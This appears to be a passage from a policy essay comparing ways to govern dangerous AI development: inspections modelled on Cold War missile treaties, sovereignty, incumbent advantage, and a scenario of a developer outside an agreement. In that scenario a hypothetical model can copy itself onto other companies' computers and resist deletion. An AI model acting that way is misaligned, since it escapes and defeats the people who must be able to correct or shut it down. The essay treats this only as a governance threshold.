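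The first objection is partly right, since no treaty has yet put foreign inspectors inside a Chinese AI company. But the same doubts applied to the Soviet Union. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched a rocket factory in Utah. Those inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would, because a missile is large and hard to mistake for anything else. The precedent shows that a closed state may admit inspectors if its rival does the same, but it does not show that inspectors would know what to look for in a data centre.

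The employees had asked for better tools to check compliance, so a serious agreement could wait until those tools existed. Scher and colleagues propose letting the United States and China each gather their own evidence, so that neither has to trust an international committee. This answers the objection that an agreement would be naive better than the objection that it would restrain the two countries unequally. If one country hides its projects better than the other, the same rules will still restrain it less.

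The United States would join a treaty through its own constitutional procedure and could normally withdraw. Accepting inspections in exchange for the right to inspect a rival would limit American sovereignty, but it would also be an exercise of it. This argument is weaker for a ban meant to last decades, with a council that could change the thresholds. American voters could not remove the Chinese half of that council, and Congress might have to accept limits it had never debated. Requiring each national legislature to approve any stricter limit would reduce this problem but slow decisions.

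The suspicion that a ban on larger models would benefit incumbents deserves more attention than it usually gets. The ban would hurt the leading companies' plans, but they could keep selling their existing models while nobody was allowed to train a better one. Members of the agreement could tax the profits from those sales or require the companies to license their models cheaply.

Scher and colleagues also respond to the fear of authoritarian control, arguing that without an agreement, a superintelligence could leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. This is a fair reply if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If it is distant, governments would be taking on new powers to track chips and researchers long before anyone could build what those powers are meant to prevent.

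### A developer outside the agreement

Suppose several governments agree that a model is too dangerous if it can copy itself onto other companies' computers and resist deletion. A developer in a country outside the agreement finds that its new model can do both but continues its work. An engineer leaks the findings to a newspaper.

**Under a soft network**, government testing institutes ask the developer for access. The developer may agree, to reassure foreign customers, but it can refuse. The governments then hold an emergency meeting of the kind the Finnish and Norwegian signatories want, share what they know, and warn their banks and power companies. Each government decides whether to ban the developer's products. If the finance network is a guide, a formal blacklisting would take much longer. That network put Kenya on its grey list more than a year after the country's critical evaluation.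 If the developer publishes the model's weights in the meantime, later penalties cannot undo the release.

**Under a treaty**, inspectors still have no right to enter, because the country never consented. But members with a chip register might have noticed months earlier that the country was buying far more chips than it needed, and could have started talks before there was a dangerous model. Once the results leak, the treaty obliges every member to stop selling the country chips and cloud computing, though the developer keeps the chips it already has.

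Members would find it hard to justify using force against AI projects in countries that have not joined. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and developing a model in a laboratory is not an armed attack. Some strategists in Hatz's review suggest that rivals could deter such projects by threatening to sabotage them, but even a threat that works between two great powers might start a war if one side misjudged it. Incentives may be more effective. Scher and colleagues propose security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for countries that join, and a small country might value those more than one company's success.

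**Under constitutional law**, the country could not defend itself by saying it had never joined. After examining the evidence, a court could order the developer to shut the model down at once and hear its objections afterwards. The country's own judges and police would be responsible for carrying out the order, and if they did, the model could be offline within days. If the government protected the developer instead, other states would have to use much the same sanctions as under the treaty, except that no country could lawfully supply what the others withheld.

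The outcome would also depend heavily on the developer's country. A small state that imports all its chips might give way under any of the three systems, though perhaps too late under the first. If the developer were American or Chinese, foreign governments could not stop it under any of them. A court might declare the project illegal, but only the developer's own government could safely shut it down. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up would at least let that government warn the other, if it knew about the model and chose to use the channel.
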